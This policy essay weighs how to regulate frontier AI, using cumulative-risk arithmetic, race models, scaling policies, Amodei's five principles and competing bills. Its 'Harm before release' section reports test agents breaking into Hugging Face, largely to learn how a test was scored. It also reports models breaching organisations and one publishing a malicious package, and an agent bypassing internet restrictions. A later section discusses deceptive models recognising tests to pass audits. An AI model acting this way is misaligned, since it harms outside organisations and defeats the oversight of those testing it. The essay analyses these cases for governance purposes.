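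Opponents of warrants have good reasons to doubt these numbers. But if they would oppose warrants even if the numbers were right, they must accept that some people will suffer because of their principle. Campbell-Bannerman accepted this when he backed the repeal of the Contagious Diseases Acts.

Supporters of torture warrants must accept that courts will mistakenly authorise the torture of some innocent people. They must also accept that their reasoning rules out no practice in principle. Dershowitz accepted this when Schulz asked him about prisoner rape.

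## Whether the same arithmetic applies to dangerous AI

Governments already count overdose deaths and bankruptcies, and people who argue about torture warrants can at least imagine counting the prisoners tortured. But the harm people fear most from advanced AI would happen once or not at all, so there is no yearly total to compare.

### A few developers and many bystanders

For ordinary AI harms, such as fraud committed with a chatbot, multiplying the harm per act by the number of acts still gives the total harm. But supporters of a ban on superintelligence mainly worry about a catastrophe, such as people losing control of an AI system more capable than they are.

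Millions of people place bets, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, which should make the companies easier to monitor. Because there are so few, each company also reacts to what the others do. An AI company may hurry because a rival has trained a better model, whereas a gambler rarely bets more because a stranger has placed a bet.

Most of the harm from dangerous AI would fall on people who never chose to take the risk, so the argument that adults may risk their own health or savings doesn't apply. Each AI company also has too little reason to be careful, because it gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Gan (2026) calls this the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

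A catastrophe is also hard to study in advance. Packham could compare counties with and without needle exchanges, but nobody can compare many worlds with and without AI rules. A good safety record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each generation of models had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, five generations in a row would pass safely about 90% of the time. At a 10% chance, they would still do so about 59% of the time.

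### Adding up the risk over several generations

Let p be the probability that one generation of frontier models causes a catastrophe, and n the number of generations. The world gets through one generation with probability 1 − p. If the risks are independent, it gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without special rules companies would build ten generations of AI over some period, each with a 2% risk. Regulation would halve the risk of each generation, but it would reassure investors and voters, so companies would build 20. A ban would stop all the lawful developers, but secret ones would still build three generations, each three times as dangerous because no outsiders would test it.

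| | Generations | Risk of each | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 10 | 2% | 18.3% |
| Regulation | 20 | 1% | 18.2% |
| Leaky ban | 3 | 6% | 16.9% |

The ban has the lowest cumulative risk by a small margin, but small changes in the assumptions would change the ranking. Regulation would have the lowest risk, at 14.0%, if it led to 15 generations instead of 20. The ban would have the highest, at 21.9%, if secret developers built four generations instead of three. Even with three secret generations, the ban is safer than regulation only if the risk of each is below about 6.5%.

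When p is small, the cumulative risk is close to n times p, so the earlier break-even rules still roughly hold. A rule that halves the risk of each generation reduces the total unless it doubles the number of generations. The most questionable part of the example is therefore the assumption of 20 generations. Building frontier models is already legal, so a strict licence might well lead to fewer generations than no rules would. With ten generations at 1% each, the cumulative risk would be only 9.6%. Anyone who uses this kind of example against regulation has to explain why regulation would lead to more generations.

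The assumption of independence matters too. Suppose all developers train their models by the same method, and there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw. A flawed method creates a 20% risk of catastrophe in each generation, and a sound one creates no risk. The first generation's risk is still 2%, but the cumulative risk over ten generations is only 8.9%. If regulation halves the risk in the flawed case and doubles the number of generations, the total is 8.8%. If a ban reduces the number of generations to three but secret developers triple the risk in the flawed case, the total is 9.4%, and the ban is now the worst option. Reducing the number of generations helps less here, because a flawed method would probably cause a catastrophe within three secret generations and a sound one never would.

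### Why a delay helps only if people use it

If a ban postpones ten generations by five years and then lapses, people gain five safer years, which is worth a lot, but the eventual risk is still 18.3%. If researchers used those years to halve p, that risk would fall to 9.6%.

Gan's model covers AI development from a system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts in every field. In the model, each month that people use a powerful system carries some risk, and so does each step of training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both risks, and in Gan's baseline a year of it cuts the risk at every later stage by about 64%. Going slower gives researchers more time before each step, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months. If safety research didn't reduce the risk, going slower would increase the total.

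| | Time to reach the end point | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Common limit, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common limit that is best for the companies | 69 months | 6% |

The best common limit is almost a ban on progress, since companies would use 0.06% of their computing power to make models more capable, compared with 50% when they race each other.

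The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as illustrations rather than estimates. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common limit still cuts it to 3.8%. But both versions assume that safety knowledge keeps growing at a steady rate while capabilities barely advance. If researchers can learn to control a powerful model only by studying one, they would learn much less from a long delay at an earlier stage.

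Stopping altogether may not be safe either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if a risky technology already exists, further progress can lower the danger by bringing solutions sooner. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero.

### Why competitors cut corners

In these examples p is given, but developers partly choose it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

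A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, the team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

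s = µ / (en)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. With µ = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger. A larger µ reduces it, because skill then matters more and cutting corners helps less. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is more likely to be a skilled team that doesn't need to cut corners.

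A regulator could therefore help by limiting the number of developers, or by requiring a minimum level of safety so that nobody gains by going below it. The same reasoning suggests that secret development might be especially dangerous, because developers who are willing to break a ban may be very hostile to one another, and no regulator sets a minimum level of safety for them.

The danger of a race also depends on how much a small lead is worth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a slight lead makes victory much more likely. In Gan's model, making the commercial prize half as sensitive to arriving early cuts the risk from 75% to 49%.

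Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI are worth little because they don't last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up safety for speed soon loses what it gained. This is a good reply to someone who wants a lasting commercial lead, but a weaker one to someone who expects recursive self-improvement, which might make a lead of a few months permanent.

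Companies that are behind may take the greatest risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a state far behind usually waits, but a capable and very hostile one may gamble on an unsafe technology before it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind in a short game where pairs of people raced and chose between safe and unsafe development. People playing such a game may not behave like a company's board.

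### When better safety leads to more risk

A developer might respond to a safety breakthrough by building something more dangerous. Suppose a company is willing to accept a 2% risk and has held back a more capable model because its risk is 4%. Researchers then find a method that halves the risk of every model. The company could now release its present model at 1% risk, or the more capable one at 2%, which would leave the public no safer than before. This is risk compensation, and competition gives companies another reason to do it.

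Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, offer a tool for exploring when this happens. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that it depends on how careful companies already are. Fairly careful companies stay well below the highest performance they could reach, so they can respond to a small safety improvement by taking more risk. Reckless companies may already be building the most capable systems they can, in which case the same improvement makes them safer. A large enough improvement helps in both cases, because even careful companies eventually reach the limit of what they can build.

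In the model, total risk ends up higher than before only under stricter conditions. The improvement has to apply at every level of performance, and the winner has to depend on performance in a particular mathematical way. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

Gan's results also suggest that companies would offset part of a safety improvement by racing faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%. The companies then speed up, and the risk settles at 66%. Across all the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain in safety. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and none of this work measures how real AI companies respond to a breakthrough. But they are a reason to combine safety research with limits on speed, which would stop companies from offsetting the gain.

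### Whether rivals can slow down together

If only one company slows down, most of the danger remains. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies adopts the common limit, its rivals cut back only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction they would achieve if all three kept to the limit.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and study firms that want to stop only if their rivals stop. In their model, if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both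 stop at or before a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, they may race until a disaster happens.

Better monitoring doesn't always help. When firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt each one to keep going until it sees the other stop. The problem disappears if detection is fast enough.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold, which marks what researchers know how to control, advances steadily, and a disaster is possible whenever the leading firm is beyond it. If the danger beyond the threshold is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can restrain themselves without any government, because each expects racing to ruin both. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. A pause doesn't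 end the danger at once, since models already beyond the threshold remain risky until safety research catches up.

Faster safety progress makes restraint more likely in this model because, when the threshold advances faster, firms that stay within it can also advance faster, so they lose less by holding back. But a new safeguard that makes it less dangerous to go beyond the threshold makes racing more attractive, as the idea of risk compensation predicts. A regulator who relied on safeguards of this second kind could lead firms that had been holding back to start racing.

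The two models also give opposite results on openness. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information increases the danger. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if teams learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety only once, so they can't punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Real companies train one AI model after another and can change course when a rival does. This makes *Cooperating against Catastrophe* more realistic on this point, and it supports making companies disclose what their unreleased models can do.

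### Amodei's "race to the top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risks of AI development depend on how companies train their models, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and says the right choices can make the risks very small. This is consistent with the formula for cumulative risk, because p can differ for each generation.

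He argues from this premise that a careful company can reduce the danger by joining the industry. It can publish safety methods for others to copy, and it can attract good staff and customers by behaving responsibly, so that rivals have to match it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this.

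Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration. He argues that Anthropic's example makes rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even the best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but says the effect is weaker.

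Suppose a careful entrant leads the whole industry to cut the risk of each generation from 2% to 1.5%. By the break-even rule, this helps as long as the number of generations grows by less than about a third. With 13 generations instead of 10, the cumulative risk falls from 18.3% to 17.8%, but with 14 it rises to 19.1%. If it takes about ten generations to reach superintelligence however fast companies go, the entrant might not increase the number. Going faster would still leave less time for safety research, so the entrant helps only if it lowers the risk by more than that lost time would have.

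Amodei's premise is sound, since a developer who tests a model and fixes what goes wrong is surely safer than one who doesn't. But it doesn't follow that careful development can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz says he can't find Amodei's reasons for believing this, or for believing that Anthropic would notice if it were false. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice to fit in, which could give other companies a false idea of how much it matters. Neither writer measures how much Anthropic has improved its rivals' safety or sped them up.

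Economic models don't settle the question in general. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that a cautious public developer can improve welfare under some conditions. This gives some support to the case for a careful entrant, but Anthropic, unlike a public body, has to earn money from its models. The paper also finds that when there are too many firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect to lose by it on average.

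### Harm before release

A company can cause harm with a model it has never released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

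Anthropic had similar failures. Its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Then in September an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

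These incidents were far from catastrophic, so they are weak evidence of the size of p. But they show that some of the risk comes before release. Suppose that of the 2% risk in the invented example, 0.5 points come from training and testing and 1.5 points from release. A licence that halved only the risk from release would leave 1.25% per generation. Over 20 generations, the cumulative risk would be 22.2%, which is higher than the risk with no special rules. A rule that requires more tests of dangerous abilities could even raise the risk if companies run those tests on badly isolated computers.

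A ban that covers only the sale or release of a model would have the same gap. Closing it would require inspectors to watch training and testing inside the companies, which is already hard when the companies cooperate. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. A developer working in secret would have strong reasons not to report that its agents had carried out an attack.

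## Whether AI safety rules lend approval to dangerous development

Outsiders see little of what an AI company does before it releases a model, and companies wrote the first rules for frontier AI themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, in which it promised to have certain safeguards in place before it built or released more capable models. If tests showed that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. If Anthropic couldn't do so in time, it would stop training stronger models until it could.

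### The 2023 argument over responsible scaling

People who feared an AI catastrophe disagreed about whether to welcome scaling policies. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, saw them as conditional pauses that specify what triggers a stop and what ends it, whereas a demand to stop now doesn't specify when a company may start again. He also thought voluntary promises would make laws easier to pass, because once most companies had agreed to a standard, a government could impose it on the few reckless ones.

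Paul Christiano, whose research group had helped develop the idea, thought good policies could greatly reduce the risk and make regulation more likely, but that a long, well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk more. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and that even decades might not be enough to prepare. He would have had the world pause immediately if it had been up to him, but he was less sure that a partial pause would help.

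These defenders did not think AI companies were ready for what they were building. They accepted a conditional promise because they thought they could get it, and hoped it would lead to something stronger.

Critics thought it would have the opposite effect. Siméon Campos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, complained that the policies left out basic parts of risk management, such as stating how large a chance of disaster the company would accept. He also thought the name "responsible scaling" was misleading because it implies that a company can scale up responsibly. ControlAI, a British campaign group, argued that companies were using the policies to keep building and put off real regulation. Promising to stop under certain conditions also implies that it is acceptable to continue until then.

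In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the promise to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is good evidence for the critics, because a voluntary pledge is most useful when rivals are close behind, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to drop it.

But the defenders were right that the policies would spread. Other leading developers published similar ones, and California later passed SB 53, which has required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it since January 2026. However, a developer may change its plan, including any commitment to pause, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its conditional pledge to pause, and did not prevent this.

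Although no pledge required it, Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment (making the model's aims match its developers' intentions). Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is still far shorter than the pause debated in 2023.

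### Amodei's five principles

Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), current models are full of useful evidence, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still opposes stopping altogether, but on 30 November he proposed five principles for a law that would slow companies down:

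1. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block those that were too dangerous.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a new model to help build the next one.
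5. The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in its safeguards.

Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, according to a Turkish news report, *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, yapay zeka mevzuatı için 5 ilke ve 60-90 gün*. The idea of resident evaluators comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

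Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a company could use its newest model to build a successor in 30 days, it could produce about 12 generations a year without a wait. A 90-day wait would stretch each generation to 120 days and cut that to three a year. If building a successor took 180 days instead, the wait would only cut the rate from about two a year to one every nine months. So the rule has the greatest effect when AI is doing most of the work, which is also when people have the least time to notice a problem.

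Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. In the 30-day example, this wait would still allow about eight generations a year. Amodei wants a qualified agency to be able to extend the legal wait, but the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety organisation CivAI, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026).

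These principles are much stricter than the 2023 policies because a government could enforce them and companies couldn't delete them. They also cover training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents began. But much of the plan works only if someone can judge whether a model is safe.

### Whether anybody can judge a safety case

An objection appeared on the same day as Amodei's essay. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project criticise a whole class of plans. Under these plans, a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, it must stop development until it has answered their concerns. The argument against this runs as follows:

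1. Once a model is powerful enough to do serious harm, nobody knows, even in principle, how to show convincingly that it is safe.
2. Auditors will therefore have to rely on judgements without clear principles, and people will dispute their decisions.
3. There will be heavy pressure to let AI progress continue.
4. When the evidence is unclear and the pressure is all on one side, auditors will probably approve dangerous models.
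5. Companies will then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

The claim that nobody can yet make a compelling case is plausible. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has harmful aims and is hiding them. The model then passes a long series of tests. A harmless model would pass them 95% of the time, but a deceptive one might recognise many of the tests and pass 60% of the time. Passing would reduce the auditor's estimate only to about 14%. To reduce it to 1%, the auditor would need evidence about 25 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a deceptive one. Nobody has a test that provides such evidence for a model clever enough to recognise that it is being tested.

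The best reply is that an auditor who can't tell whether a model is safe should refuse to approve it. If the company has to prove safety and no proof is possible, the rule works as a pause. The objection therefore depends on the claim that auditors will give in to pressure.

Drug regulators have sometimes resisted pressure to approve a product. In 1960 an American company asked the FDA to let it sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Companies did not routinely test drugs for harm to unborn children, and the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. But she thought the company's evidence was poor, and she kept sending its application back even though the company complained to her superiors. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which had affected thousands of babies. Kelsey made the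 right decision without a mature science of risk. The law let her refuse if the company had not shown that the drug was safe, and the company could not go to a more lenient reviewer.

However, the company had given thalidomide to American doctors for loosely run trials, and the drug harmed some babies in the United States too. An AI rule that blocked only the release of models could likewise fail to prevent harm from unreleased ones.

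Kelsey also had to refuse only one of many sedatives. A regulator who blocked every frontier model would hold up companies worth trillions of dollars while politicians warned about China. So Westover and Sheffield may well be right about the pressure, but how much it affects decisions depends on who appoints the auditors, who pays them, and what happens when they can't agree.

Even weak auditors might reduce the danger. Suppose they stop one dangerous model in five and approve the other four. By the break-even rule, the gain disappears only if the approval system leads companies to produce at least 25% more dangerous models. That could happen if approval reassured investors and customers, or made legislators reluctant to act. Nobody has measured any of these effects for AI. Companies are also already doing, without approval, the dangerous development that they are predicted to continue under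 an approval system.

Westover and Sheffield raise a separate objection, which would hold even if auditors had a "magic box" that always identified dangerous releases. Thieves might still steal a company's methods and build the dangerous model themselves. Other countries might not believe a promise to stop later, whereas they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now. And if companies could avoid trouble by releasing fewer models and testing them less, the public would know less about what AI could do.

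Amodei's plan meets part of this objection. It covers risks from training as well as release, the tests would be compulsory, and he wants stronger protection against theft. It also includes the fixed waiting period, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe.

Westover and Sheffield's alternative includes a very similar waiting period. As a stopgap, they suggest forbidding companies to use any model less than six months old for AI research, or limiting how much computing power companies use for that research. They would then seek an international ban until researchers know how to build powerful AI safely. They also accept that risk assessment should help governments decide how fast to go. The disagreement over the waiting period is therefore largely about whether it should last 60 to 90 days or about 180. A fixed wait is also less likely to look like an endorsement, since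 people rarely take a delay as proof that a product is safe.

### What drug approval depends on

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why FDA approval is meaningful. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product before taking the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Other rules only require firms to test and publish. SB 53, for example, makes developers disclose their risk assessments, but a bad assessment doesn't by itself prevent release.

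Testing improves when a regulator can refuse approval. A drug company needs that approval, so it runs the trials the regulator wants, in the way the regulator wants. It usually tests more than it would by choice, because the regulator demands stronger evidence of safety. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable firm wants to keep the regulator's trust for its next application. AI companies depend on new models in much the same way, so this incentive should work on them too.

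But drug approval depends on conditions that AI meets only partly. One is that the regulator knows what it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval, whereas an AI company can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or run a thousand copies together. Models that seem safe individually may be dangerous as a group, as the Hugging Face attack suggested.

The regulator also has to measure the risk. Drug reviewers know many of the harms a drug can cause, such as liver damage, and can count how often they happen. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, researchers can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. No similar calculation exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Carpenter and Ezell call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that people can't reliably put a probability on the harm.

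Finally, the regulator must be able to see development and testing. Drug trials are hard to hide because they need hospitals, doctors and patients, but an AI company can train and test a model inside its own data centre. Embedded evaluators could help, as long as they could report their findings to someone outside the company with power to act. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best in an industry with few firms, so the small number of frontier developers may also help.

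"An FDA for AI?" concludes that a simple copy of the FDA would be a poor fit for frontier AI, but that regulators could learn by experimenting and by improving their tests. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can judge safety cases yet, because the FDA's standards also developed over time, alongside pharmacology and statistics. But some early drugs harmed patients while the FDA was learning, and it could take those drugs off the market. A regulator can't recall a model that has escaped, or one whose developer has published it for anyone to download.

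### What a company earns by complying

Approval is most useful to a company if it has legal force. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify AI developers that choose to take part. In return, the proposal explicitly offers those developers protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models.

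Protecting certified companies from lawsuits would give companies a reason to accept standards that no law forced on them, but it could also remove a reason to do more than the standards required. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm. A company that had to pay for the harm would install it. A certified company would save $10 million by leaving it out, unless the certifier required it. The protection may weaken incentives less for catastrophes, where the threat of lawsuits is already weak because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

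SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, followed a similar design. It would have let a company use its model's certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct, without giving the audited companies any new protection.

The table compares what these rules and proposals offer. SB 813 and AB 1405 appear as legislators introduced them.

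| | New power to block a model? | Compliance defence? | Stricter rules pre-empted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, including withdrawal and recall | No general defence | Largely, for member states |
| California SB 53 | No | No | Only rules made by local governments in California |
| California SB 813 | No | Yes, for certified models | No |
| California AB 1405 | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | None outside New York |
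| White House Accord | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Only through a court, for imminent mass harm | No | Yes, many state rules on frontier AI |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Yes, including training | No | Not in most areas |

Only SB 813 contains a full compliance defence, which counts against the general claim that AI safety rules shield companies from lawsuits. But a company can benefit from compliance without one. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as some evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. A developer could likewise tell a jury that it followed its published plan and that outside auditors found nothing wrong.

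Of the AI laws already in force, the EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest power to block models. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the Act mostly exempts research and testing before release, so it leaves the gap that Amodei's first principle is meant to close. It also prevents member states from adding many restrictions of their own, so a country that later wanted to ban frontier AI might first have to get European law changed.

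The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this prohibition and left a law that is much closer to California's and relies on published plans and incident reports.

The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* describes SB 53's requirements for developers, which include reporting safety incidents within 15 days and protecting whistleblowers. These requirements do not amount to official approval of a model, but the public may think they do, just as many American smokers assumed the government had evaluated their brand of cigarettes. Legislators could reduce the confusion by forbidding companies to advertise that a regulator has checked their models, as Congress did for tobacco.

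The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, has the weakest controls. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. Amodei welcomed it but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company backed out, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). At the signing ceremony, the companies gained public recognition as partners in safety in return for promises they can break. That recognition is closer to endorsement than anything in SB 53, though the accord leaves Congress and the states free to pass stricter laws.

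### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would have required the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and submit to regular outside evaluation. A company spokesperson said the bill would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

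The power to block covered only foreseeable and imminent risks of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that this excluded fraud and models that might kill only a few people.

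Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that California's laws use similar thresholds. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for and report on, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could step in. Requiring companies to report only on very large dangers is reasonable. Making the government wait until such a danger is imminent is much riskier, because the evidence may not become clear until it is too late to act.

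The draft narrowed this power further by requiring the Department of Commerce to persuade a federal judge in Washington, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm the public might suffer if the model stayed in use (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

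The evaluators had weak incentives to be strict. They had to register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. A company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Registration could make evaluators look officially approved even though no official had checked their competence, which is the kind of approval that Westover and Sheffield fear.

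The draft would also have overridden much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, another state law on frontier AI. It would have kept child safety laws and, according to Anthropic, the ordinary state law under which victims can sue. It was also worded to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than under present law.

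Events in June support that conclusion. According to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models from 12 June until the start of July. Anthropic's draft bill barred every agency except the Department of Commerce from suspending a model, and the department would have had to go to a judge to do so. The bill would probably have prevented the June suspension.

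Anthropic had reasons besides profit to want such a limit. *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, in The Straits Times, reports that the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February. A president who dislikes one AI company could use an emergency power to punish it while sparing a more dangerous rival. Bullock accepted this argument when the draft leaked. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, from thezvi, quotes him as calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other frontier companies had offered. He also praised its rules on auditors' access to information. Requiring a judge's approval could protect against political revenge, but the draft could have kept that protection with a lower threshold and a fairer test for the judge.

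Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. That bill would give the government wider powers to make rules and halt dangerous models, and require licences for evaluators. It grew out of a June draft that would have fined companies up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The June draft would also have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Both that freeze and the draft's auditing and transparency duties would then have expired unless Congress renewed them.

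An expiry date makes pre-emption less dangerous because, as with Dolben's Act, legislators have to look at the subject again. But three years is a long time in AI. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged the Obernolte–Trahan framework the best federal proposal to date, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. A federal rule can be better than no rules and still be worse than the state laws it replaces.

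### Anthropic's lobbying and its answer

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. Its draft bill is better evidence of what the company asked for, since the spending total doesn't show that.

After Amodei published his five principles, Bullock was much harsher than he had been in October. He called the essay very good but said Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". According to Common Dreams, he said the company had used its influence to support only one federal bill, which did not try to do what the essay described. He didn't think this was an accident, and he thought Anthropic's lobbying was consistent with a company that wanted to race towards recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible.

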